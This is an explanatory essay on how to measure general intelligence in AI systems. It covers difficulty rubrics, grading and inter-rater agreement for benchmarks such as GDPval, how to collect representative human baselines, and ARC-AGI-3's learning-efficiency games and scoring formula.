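The rubric below is an invented example for one ability, working out what other people know, believe and want. Nobody has tried it on people or models.

| Level | What the item requires | Item | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applying a wish that the text states | Omar loves tea and can't stand coffee. The café sells both. What does he order? | The solver has to use Omar's preference, but doesn't have to infer it. |
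| 2 | Keeping one person's belief apart from the facts | Maya leaves a key in a tin and goes out. Omar moves it to a drawer. Where will Maya look first? | The key is in the drawer, but Maya missed the move and will look in the tin. |
| 3 | Tracking a belief about a belief | The same, but Maya secretly watches Omar through the window. Where will she look, and where does Omar expect her to look? | Maya knows about the drawer, but Omar doesn't know that she knows. |
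| 4 | Choosing an action for its effect on someone's beliefs | The key is in the drawer. Maya has time to search either the drawer or the tin, and Omar wants her to miss the key. She is sure that he always lies, and he knows this. Where should he say it is? | The solver has to work backwards from where Maya should search. Omar should tell the truth, because she will then try the tin. |
| 5 | Inferring several hidden motives and predicting reactions to something new | Twelve short messages show four siblings arguing over whether to sell their late mother's house. Two hide their real reasons. Write a proposal that all four would accept. | No message states the hidden reasons, and the solver has to satisfy four people at once. |

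Small details of wording can change an item's level. If the level 3 item asked only where Omar expects Maya to look, a solver could copy the level 2 answer and be right by accident. The level 4 item also requires some logic, so it is useful for scoring this ability only if its demand for logic is no higher than level 4.

The order of the levels is a guess until people have tried the items. Suppose 99, 96, 80, 60 and 15 percent of adults solve the five items, from easiest to hardest. The rubric's order would be right, but the population rule would put the items at levels 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The rule leaves plenty of room for feats that one person in 10,000 can manage, but puts most of what ordinary people can do into its bottom three levels. An AGI suite needs more detail in that range, which is another reason to publish verbal levels together with the share of people who reach them.

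The first four items each have a single correct answer, but the fifth needs a rubric. A proposal could earn one point for each hidden reason it takes into account and one for each sibling whose needs it meets, and need five of the six points to pass. Two graders could still disagree about whether the proposal meets the youngest sister's needs.

### Grading open-ended answers

ADeLe mostly avoids this problem because Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones. Two language models graded each answer against the correct one, and the team discarded the roughly 12 percent of items on which the two graders didn't clearly agree about GPT-4o's answer. In a manual check of 100 grades, 98 were right. This approach works well for exam questions but excludes most of what people do at work.

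*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, nursing and engineering work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes a professional several hours. For the 220 tasks in the public set, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

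Comparing whole pieces of work has some advantages over awarding points. Graders don't need to foresee every good answer, and the human baseline is part of the test. The score can also keep rising after models match the professionals, since a model can win more of the comparisons.

In the 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Experts rated its work better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. That result is over a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models. Because this rate includes ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50 percent. For example, if it won 45 percent of comparisons, lost 45 percent and tied the rest, its win-or-tie rate would be 55 percent.

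A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When experts looked again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3 percent of these losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. An answer rubric for a high level should therefore list errors that fail an answer no matter how good the rest of it is.

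A preference also doesn't show which ability produced the better work. Claude stood out for appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its formatting, among other things, its win rate rose by five percentage points. To turn such results into an ability profile, graders would need to score accuracy and presentation separately, and annotators would need to rate how much of each ability a task requires. GDPval records how long the tasks take and how difficult experts find them, but it doesn't include those ability ratings.

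The blinding was imperfect too. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but did not change the style of the outputs, and xAI's model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

### Agreement beyond chance

If graders disagree about which answers are good, a model's level will depend on who grades it. The simplest check is to have two people grade the same answers and count how often they agree, but they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

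κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers. They both pass 82 and both fail 2, so they agree on 84 percent. If they had passed 90 percent at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, which gives:

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

The graders agree barely more often than they would by chance. If each had passed 50 of the 100 answers and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.68. Agreement of 84 percent can therefore be barely better than chance or fairly good, depending on how many answers each grader passes.

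Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, and that an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66 percent of the time. They count a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. They say that kappa is less directly applicable to such ordered ratings, but a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit in just this way. The correction matters here. If every grader preferred the model 45 percent of the time, preferred the human 45 percent of the time and called the rest ties, chance agreement on their measure would be about 50.5 percent. The corrected figures would then be:

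Experts with one another: (0.71 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.41

Automated grader with experts: (0.66 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.31

The 45–10–45 split is an assumption, but any similar split gives similar results. After correcting for chance, an automated grader that seems nearly as good as an expert agrees with experts about a quarter less than they agree with each other. The experts' own agreement is also modest, so one expert's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence. GDPval deals with this by collecting nine comparisons per task for each model.

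Demand annotations need the same scrutiny. The agreement index that Zhou and colleagues use corrects for chance by assuming that random raters would choose all six levels equally often. In the spatial reasoning sample, however, the human consensus and GPT-4o both rated 29 of the 50 items at level 0, so an annotator who nearly always answered "0" would often have agreed with the human consensus.

### When the grader is a model

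AI graders are faster and cheaper than experts, but some of their errors come from practical limits. GDPval's automated grader had no internet access, could run only one programming language, struggled with sounds other than speech, and couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks.

Bias is a more serious problem. The same grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute for it.

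*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, relies on an AI judge for its GDPval comparisons. The judge isn't told which work is the AI system's, and the order of the pieces is balanced. Three AI judges agreed exactly on 72 to 77 percent of comparisons. This shows the results don't depend entirely on one judge, but all three could share a bias, such as favoring polished formatting, that their agreement can't reveal.

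Even an unbiased grader can distort levels. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 20 percent of good answers and wrongly passes 10 percent of bad ones. A model that actually succeeds on 50 percent of the items will score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45 percent, and one that succeeds on 80 percent will score 66 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21, and each model's success curve will cross 50 percent at too low a level. Testers can correct for this by having experts also grade a random sample of each model's answers. Every model needs its own sample because the grader's error rates may differ between models.

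### Levels from educational goals

Teachers have long sorted learning goals with a taxonomy named after the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, which runs from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, propose to grade AI engineers in the same way. They work at P-1 AI, a company that wants to automate the design of physical systems. Most of their examples concern a delivery drone with four propellers:

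| Level | Example task |
|---|---|
| 1: Remember | State the equation for a propeller's thrust |
| 2: Understand | Identify the propeller's size, pitch and type from a description of the drone |
| 3: Apply | Work out how thrust changes if the propeller grows from 18 to 20 inches at the same speed |
| 4: Analyse | Explain why the drone can't lift 12 kg at a given motor speed |
| 5: Create | Design a drone that carries 6 kg and hovers for 12 minutes within a limit on current |
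| 6: Reflect | Explain which assumptions made a different drone, designed for efficient cruising, climb poorly at high altitude |

The tasks are meant to get harder at higher levels in three ways. They progress from evaluating a given design to producing one from requirements, from static properties to behaviour over time, and from problems with fixed options to open-ended ones.

However, these levels describe the kind of task more than its difficulty. Stating the thrust equation is level 1, but most people would find it harder than looking up the propeller's size in the description, which is level 2. Designing a simple bracket would count as creating, but it is easier than recalling an obscure safety standard. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate their battery with Bloom's levels. The levels predicted success on familiar tasks with an AUROC of only 0.66, compared with 0.73 for a single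 difficulty rating and 0.84 for the full set of demands. They used a general version of the taxonomy on general benchmarks, so the engineering version might do better on engineering tasks.

Bloom's levels are more useful for deciding how to grade. Neema and colleagues expect software to check answers at the first three levels, since most questions there have a definite answer. At level 4, a simulator can test whether a proposed repair works. At level 5, software can verify that a design stays within its limits on weight, power and voltage, and compare it with existing designs. Level 6 often still needs a human grader. A suite could use Bloom's levels to cover every kind of task, and then use a demand rubric to place easy and hard items within each kind.

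## Why human baselines matter and how to collect them

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same items given to the AI system. Without one, a score of 70 percent could mean that the system outperforms nearly everyone, or that it fails at things most people find easy. A demand rubric describes what an item requires, but only testing people shows how many can do it.

The original ARC puzzles, forerunners of ARC-AGI-2, show how much a human baseline depends on how human performance is measured. In *H-ARC* (2024), the average participant solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles in the evaluation set, with three attempts at each, but 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one participant. A system that scored 70 percent would beat the average participant but fall far short of what the participants solved collectively.

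Designers can misjudge difficulty even when they are trying to write easy items. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks, started with 315 prompts that had passed a review for being easy to solve with common sense or perception. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people tried each prompt without calculators, web search or AI. On 64 of the prompts, about a fifth, fewer than three of the four answered correctly. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to human mistakes rather than to flawed prompts. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

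AI models' failures don't show how hard a task is for people, either. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did worst on the mathematical and reasoning prompts (76 to 77 percent right) and best on the pictures (84 percent), while models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had made at least one model fail, so the order of the categories is more informative than the percentages.

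Human data also expose wrong answer keys. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people a sample of 30 items from each of nine published benchmarks, most of them about social or moral judgment. On average, people's answers matched the key 69.7 percent of the time. On a test of recognising supportive remarks, the figure was only 45 percent, which is worse than guessing. One remark, that there is nothing wrong with discussing a woman's art, is labelled unsupportive in the key, but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average. A model that got full marks on this test would be disagreeing with most people.

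### When machines are already ahead

Once machines exceed human scores, those scores matter little for some decisions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 AI systems passed expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. If a company is choosing between two models that both outscore every person on a test, the human scores tell it little, and it would do better to compare the models directly on its own work.

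We know that models outperform experts on some tasks only because someone tested the experts, and a lead on those tasks doesn't carry over to the rest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 percent of the wrong answers from 18 recent models were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A claim to have built AGI covers the whole range of tasks that people can do, so the most important tasks are those where machines are still behind, and only human data can identify them.

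A human baseline also keeps its meaning for longer than a ranking of models. The median adult will probably score about the same on a reasoning test in 2028 as today, whereas "better than last year's best model" sets a different standard every year.

### Which people to test

Proposals for measuring AGI use different reference populations. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. *A Definition of AGI* refers to a well-educated adult, and GDPval uses experienced professionals. Many smaller studies test whoever signs up for paid tasks online. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They want to sample human ability widely, but they limit the sample to educated adults because they also want to predict how systems will do in real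 situations, which call for knowledge that people usually develop in adulthood and through schooling.

The choice can decide the result. Imagine that 1,000 adults take a test of understanding statistics in news reports, marked out of 100, and that an AI system scores 70. Nobody else scores exactly 70. The figures below are invented, and each group is part of the same 1,000 people:

| Reference population | People | Scoring below 70 | System's percentile |
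|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 750 | 75th |
| At least upper secondary education | 800 | 560 | 70th |
| University degree | 300 | 160 | 53rd |
| Use statistics at work | 150 | 60 | 40th |
| Professional statisticians | 40 | 4 | 10th |

The system is well above the human median by Burnell and colleagues' standard, but it falls short of Competent by Morris and colleagues' standard if "skilled" means using statistics at work.

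Paid online participants could fall in several places in this table, depending on who signs up. Suppose half of them have degrees, 45 percent finished only secondary school, and 5 percent didn't finish it. If they score like other people with the same schooling, the system would be at about the 67th percentile among them. Testers can correct for schooling by giving underrepresented groups more weight. People who do puzzles for money may also be unusually practised at them or unusually keen to finish, which is harder to correct for.

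Differences between real groups can be smaller than in the table. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested metacognition and three kinds of awareness in 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. The groups averaged 62.7, 65.8 and 66.7 out of 100, and the best of 18 language models scored 66.8. A lead of 0.1 points over 12 engineers is too small to support the paper's conclusion that the best model surpasses the human averages. If the engineers' scores had a standard deviation of only 5 points, their average would have a standard error of 5 / √12 ≈ 1.4 points. The paper also compares the best of 18 models with an average person. The median model scored 57.9, below all three group averages.

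For abilities that nearly everyone uses, such as remembering instructions or following a conversation, Burnell and colleagues' population is a sensible choice. It leaves out many people who are generally intelligent but had little schooling, so it sets a somewhat higher bar than what people in general can do. A suite also has to specify which country or countries the population covers, since a sample that represents Germany won't represent India. For specialised work such as translation, a comparison with people who have the skill is more informative. A suite can report both comparisons if it names the population next to each percentile.

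### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues describe three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties. They then give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format, tools and any worked examples the system gets. Finally, they score every person and the system on each faculty and calculate the share of people the system outperforms. If the sample has 500 people and the system outscores 340 of them on memory and 120 on attention, it is at the 68th percentile for memory and the 24th for attention. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile.

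Burnell and colleagues discuss three possible profiles. A system below the median on at least one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample and should do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample covers everything people can do. They also considered requiring a system to match the highest human score on each faculty, but the uncertainty in a maximum is hard to estimate.

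The second profile needs careful reading, because the half that the system outperforms on memory is not the same half that it outperforms on reasoning. Suppose a system is exactly at the median on all ten faculties, people's scores follow bell curves, and any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5. The share of people whom the system beats on every faculty is then:

1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9 percent

This is because ten scores with this correlation behave like ten separate random draws, each minus one shared draw. A person is below the median on all ten only if the shared draw is the largest of the eleven, which happens one time in eleven. The other 91 percent of people do better than the system on at least one faculty. The median on all ten therefore fairly describes a typical score on each faculty, but a system with those scores couldn't stand in for half of the population.

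Each percentile also needs a margin of error. Burnell and colleagues name at least three sources of uncertainty: the tasks may be poorly worded or too alike, they may not isolate the faculty they are meant to test, and a model may give different answers when it repeats a task. Testers can measure this variation in answers by running each task several times. The limited number of people in the sample adds further uncertainty, which is the easiest kind to calculate.

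### What counts as the same conditions

Small differences in how people take a test can reverse a comparison with machines. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that people understood simple English statements better than language models did. The items were short puzzles about who had kissed, greeted or avoided whom, and people got 90 percent right. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, suspected that people did so well because they could look back at the statement after reading the question. They gave the same items to 120 new participants. Those who saw the statement and question together got 85 percent right, and those who couldn't look back got 73 percent. GPT-4 scored 81 percent and Falcon-180B-Chat scored 76 percent, behind the first group but ahead of the second.

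Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading the more natural test of comprehension and conclude that the original study overestimated people. For an AGI suite, though, allowing rereading seems fairer, since a language model has the whole text available while it answers. If so, the original ranking of people above GPT-4 holds, but it had already stopped applying to the best models, because OpenAI's newer o1 got every item right.

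In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with questions about pictures. They collected 35,136 answers from 153 people and varied how long each picture stayed on the screen and whether people read the question first. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question chose the correct answer from two options 67 percent of the time. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81 percent of the time. Of 20 AI models, 13 outscored people in the first condition and 6 in the second.

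Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test. That condition still put people at a disadvantage on some items. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, people averaged 61 percent, barely above guessing, although the benchmark's creators had reported 99 percent. The details may have been too small to see on the screen. People should be able to zoom in if a model receives the full image.

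The scoring has to match as well. The main score in *Humanity's First Exam* measures reliability. Each task comes in four slightly different versions, and a model passes only if it gets all four right four times in a row, or 16 correct answers out of 16. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does this for 92.4 percent of tasks, and Kelly and colleagues present the remainder as a gap in reliability on things that people find easy. But each person answered only one version, once. On the 136 tasks in the final benchmark, 90.8 percent of people's answers were right. If a person had that chance on each of 16 independent attempts, the chance of getting them all right would be:

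0.908^16 ≈ 0.21

The real figure would probably be higher, because some people are more careful than others and would often get all 16. But the 90.8 percent is too high, because Kelly and colleagues used the same four answers to decide which tasks to keep. A task that only 60 percent of people can solve has a 48 percent chance of being solved by at least three out of four. So nobody knows whether the best model is less or more reliable than a person on these tasks. Testers could find out by giving a few dozen people all four versions, several times each, on different days.

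### How many people

Suppose that a system is truly at the median of a population and that testers compare it with a random sample of *n* people. The share of the sample that it outperforms will vary from one sample to the next, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). For 100 people, that is 5 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 60. A small sample may also contain nobody from the top 1 percent of the population, which has a chance of 0.99^*n*:

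| People tested | 95 percent interval for a system at the median | Chance of nobody from the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30th to 70th percentile | 78% |
| 100 | 40th to 60th | 37% |
| 299 | 44th to 56th | 5% |
| 1,000 | 47th to 53rd | below 0.01% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many people. A sample needs at least 299 people to have a 95 percent chance of including someone from the top 1 percent, but one or two such people aren't enough to tell the 98th percentile from the 99th. With 1,000 people, the interval around the 99th percentile runs from about 98.4 to 99.6.

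*Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* simulated the norming of psychological tests and found that a sample of about 1,000 gave reasonable precision, with only minor gains from doubling it. That result applies to data like those simulated. Researchers who want separate norms for several age groups or languages may need more people. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, advises choosing the sample size according to the kind of norms and the precision needed.

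AI researchers often use far fewer people. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) turns a detective board game into a reasoning test in which the player reads witness statements and other clues, then explains who did what. Its strengths are that the texts are not online, the answers are open-ended, and each person worked through eleven scored cases. Leelawat and Griffin report that AI models rose during 2025 from the bottom quarter of the human range to about the top 5 percent. But the human range came from five computer science students at one university. With five people, a system can outperform only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the sample, so "top 5 percent" has to come from fitting a curve to five scores. Even a system that beats all five could be much closer to average, since one at the 55th percentile would beat five random people about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

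Asking each person more questions would have made their scores more accurate, but it wouldn't have helped much with the percentile, which depends on how many people were tested. Studies that show each person only a few items can estimate each item's difficulty well without giving anyone a total score to compare with a system's.

A decent sample is not very expensive. Li and colleagues kept their human test to five hours, and Ying, Collins and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour. At that rate, testing 1,000 people for five hours each would cost $75,000 in wages, well under half the prize money in Google DeepMind's 2026 competition for new tests. Professionals cost much more, and testing 100 of them on each of 50 specialised skills would require 5,000 people. Builders with a limited budget could test a large general sample on the everyday tasks and recruit skilled samples for only a few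 professions.

### Getting people to do their best

A baseline from bored or hurried people makes machines look better by comparison. Flat pay for each completed task rewards people for finishing quickly, so Leelawat and Griffin paid their students for the time they spent, at the London Living Wage, and doubled the pay of the top scorer on each case. The bonus makes sense with five participants, but with 500, most would know they had no chance of winning it, and a small payment for each correct answer would probably work better.

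Testers also need to detect people who aren't trying. Kang and colleagues included eight attention checks and excluded anyone who missed more than two. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes another check, in which participants retried every question they had missed and then had to justify their answer. Someone who made a slip will usually correct it, while someone who is guessing between two options will be right only half the time. The second answers shouldn't count towards the score, because they would raise the score of someone who guessed at everything from 50 to 75 percent.

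Excluding people can make the average score too high, because those who give up or fail the checks may be the ones who find the test hard. *H-ARC* accounts for dropouts by filling in their missing scores with pessimistic and then optimistic guesses. It therefore reports the average on the evaluation puzzles as a range, from 55.9 to 68.9 percent, instead of exactly 64.2 percent.

Participants at home may also ask a chatbot for answers, in which case the baseline partly measures AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two websites that recruit paid participants. It flagged 8 percent of about 50 people on Prolific for using a language model, and 83.7 percent of about 50 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At those rates, if people scored 60 percent on a test by themselves and 95 percent with a chatbot, the measured baseline would be about 63 percent on Prolific and 89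 percent on Mechanical Turk.

Participants' use of AI seems manageable on the better sites. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) cites published estimates of how often participants use AI that range from 0 to 35 percent. It compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, and found that AI help was rare and came mostly from a small share of people, but that researchers routinely approved AI-assisted submissions. Participants may use AI more on tests built for machines than on ordinary surveys, because the questions are hard and have right answers. Researchers can guard against this by supervising part of the sample and checking whether the unsupervised participants score suspiciously higher. Leelawat and Griffin supervised all of their sessions by video.

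Fatigue limits how much each person can do. The full AwarenessBench has 14,381 items, so Li and colleagues chose 153 of them for people, with the same mix of difficulty. Five hours is still a long time to concentrate, and a suite with ten faculties would be better spread over several days. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave each participant two practice items and only one scored item, which prevents both tiredness and learning from earlier items. That works for finding out which sentences are hard, but a percentile requires each person to do enough items for a meaningful score. Testers can instead give everyone many items and vary the order so that no item always comes last.

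Practice items, like worked examples in a model's prompt, make sure that failures come from the task and not from misunderstanding what to do. Leelawat and Griffin first gave each student a full unscored case. People keep learning after the practice, so they start a tenth puzzle with experience from the previous nine, while a model that starts each item in a fresh session lacks that experience. To make conditions equal, testers can keep the model's earlier items in its context or compare its results with people's results on their first few items.

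Time limits depend on what the test is for. In the sentence study, people saw each word for 400 milliseconds and had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. Scores collected this way show which sentences people find hard to process, but they would be an unfair baseline for a model that can reread and reason at length. For most faculties, it is better to set a generous limit and record how long people take. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people worked at their own pace and typically needed about a minute and a half per prompt. The recorded times can show that a correct answer took one person ten seconds and another ten minutes.

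### What to report

Readers can seldom check how a human baseline was collected. Kang and colleagues reviewed the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit for people, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues rightly point out that missing documentation doesn't prove that the studies were careless. But 40 of the 47 human accuracy figures they found were above 70 percent, and authors often use such figures to argue that a benchmark is easy for people and hard for machines. Without the details, readers can't tell how much of the difference between human and machine scores comes from the test conditions.

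*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, has a checklist that would suit an AGI suite with few changes. Developers following it state how many people took the test, their qualifications, and how they were recruited. They also report the human results, the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and describe what they used instead.

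An AGI suite should report how much participants were paid, what time limits they had, and how many dropped out or failed the attention checks. It should also publish each participant's anonymous scores with basic facts such as education and occupation. Readers who think the suite chose the wrong reference population could then calculate the system's percentile among the people they care about, as long as the sample includes enough of them.

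## Testing aptitude by how fast a system learns something new

An aptitude test should show how well someone can learn, but most tests for AI systems measure how well a system already does a task, regardless of how it acquired the skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that tests of machine intelligence should measure learning instead. He later co-founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, scores a system by how few moves it needs to win a game that nobody has explained to it.

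### Chollet's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system's skill at a task depends on what its designers built in, how much it practised, and how well it learns from practice.
2. Designers can raise its skill at any task they know about by adding more built-in knowledge or more practice data.
3. A high score on a known task therefore doesn't show that the system learns well.
4. People are generally intelligent because they can pick up tasks that nobody prepared them for.
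5. A test of general intelligence should therefore measure how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had.

Chollet calls this quantity skill-acquisition efficiency. In a much simplified form, his formula for one task is:

efficiency = difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator measures how far the task differs from anything the system has encountered. Chollet defines all three quantities in terms of the lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate them for a person or a large language model.

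The second step is hard to dispute for a single task. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go after more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime, and it couldn't play anything else. The fourth step is more open to doubt. If a company could build a system skilled at every task people now do, that system would do the work we expect of AGI even if it learned slowly. Chollet's defenders can reply that people keep meeting new tasks, so a fixed set of skills would soon be out of date.

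The main objection is that efficiency depends on which prior knowledge and which resources the tester counts. A person starting a new game has an evolved sense of objects and space, and perhaps twenty years of experience with other games. A language model has been trained on a large part of the written internet, and no common unit exists for comparing the two. Choosing which resources to count raises a similar problem. Suppose one system learns a game in 20 moves with $300 of computing, and another takes 60 moves and spends 10 cents. The first system needs a third as many moves but costs 3,000 times as much.

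ARC-AGI-3 controls for prior knowledge by using only games that require very little of it. To measure the resources used, it counts moves and ignores time, computing and money. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the test, calls this an "opinionated decision" and argues that counting moves penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison between people and machines.

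### Building games that nobody has played

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and has 135 games, which ARC Prize calls environments. Anyone can play 25 of them. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models on their companies' servers, and the last 55 are fully private, for the annual competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button, and clicks on individual cells. Nothing changes until the player acts. No text explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trying things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20, in which the player has to find a way around a map, change a symbol along the way, and bring it to a matching object.

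Each game has at least six levels and several mechanics. The first level works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* describes four abilities the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning a route to it.

The designers allow only "core knowledge", basic ideas that psychologists have studied in young children. This covers how objects persist and collide, how shapes can be inside or outside one another, how things fall and bounce, and how some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and they don't use green to mean "go". That removes much of a language model's advantage in factual knowledge, but the games still use video game conventions, such as the three lives in ls20. These conventions give an advantage to people who grew up with such games and to models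 trained on text about thousands of them. Comparing regular gamers with people who never play would show how much this matters.

Every game also has to be new. To check this, the designers tested whether a single program could win two of the games while being at most half as long as two separate winning programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This check catches near-copies but not games that share most of their ideas. Suppose each game takes at least 400 lines of code to win. The pair fails only if one program of 400 lines wins both, which is no more code than either game needs alone. If the combined program takes 450 lines, the pair passes, although the second game adds only 50 lines to the first.

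Other checks guard against winning by luck. The designers added them after a 2025 competition in which entrants tried six early versions of the games. The winning program, StochasticGoose, learned which moves changed the picture and otherwise searched largely at random. It scored 12.58 percent and used 255,964 moves. ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were too easy to win by random search. For the full test, a program now makes up to a million random moves in each game, and it must not win any level after the first. Other software maps the positions a player can reach and estimates how often random play would win a level. The limit is one time in 10,000. The first level of ls20 exceeds it, at one in 355, but the designers accept some lucky wins on tutorial levels.

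### Trying the games on people

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical report gives 486. Each attended a 90-minute session and received about $130, plus $5 for each game they won. Nobody told them the test had anything to do with AI. They had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the current level. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. The average participant got through about nine games.

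ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on people, about three for each game in the final set. About ten people tried each game. If fewer than two of them won every level, the game went back to its developer, who watched recordings to see where people got stuck and then revised it.

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people won each game. Nobody won them all, since each person tried only a few. In the data for the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 percent. All ten players won the easiest game, r11l, but only 2 of 14 won bp35. According to the technical report, the private games are significantly harder, so people probably won less often there.

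Chance also helps hard games to get through. If one person in ten can win a game, the probability that at least two out of ten players win it is:

1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of such games would pass on the first trial, and revised games get another trial. There is therefore good evidence that no game is impossible for people, but not that the games are easy for them.

However, 42 percent probably underestimates what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people gave up long before the time limit. Participants received $5 for each win and had 90 minutes to play, so they could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. ARC Prize excluded a few people who did this constantly. A separate study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), asked each participant to win three of the public games while thinking aloud,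 and collected 144 wins from 64 people. If nobody played more than three games, that is a success rate of at least 75 percent, although the data may leave out people who won nothing.

### How the score works

For each level that a system completes, the score compares its number of moves with a human baseline:

level score = (human moves / system's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that also takes 10 gets 100 percent, and one that takes 20 gets 25 percent. Without the square, the second system would get 50 percent, which the designers thought too generous. The formula would give 1 percent to a system that took 100 moves, but the official test never awards that score because ARC Prize, to save money, stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible. That is true for a system that stays slow,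 but one that struggled with level 2 and then understood the game would also get no points for the later levels.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the last level is worth 6/21, or 29 percent, and level 1, the tutorial, is worth 5 percent. A level can earn at most 115 percent, and a game can earn at most the combined weight of the levels the system completed. The formula printed in the technical report would allow 132 percent for a level, because it squares the ratio after capping it, but the report's text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both give 115. The total score is the average over all games.

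Here is how four imaginary systems would do on a six-level game:

| System's play | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins all six levels in the human number of moves | 21/21 | 100% |
| Wins all six levels in twice as many moves | 0.25 × 21/21 | 25% |
| Wins four levels in the human number of moves, then gets stuck | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21 | 48% |
| Wins three levels in half as many moves, then gets stuck | 1.15 × 6/21, capped at 6/21 | 29% |

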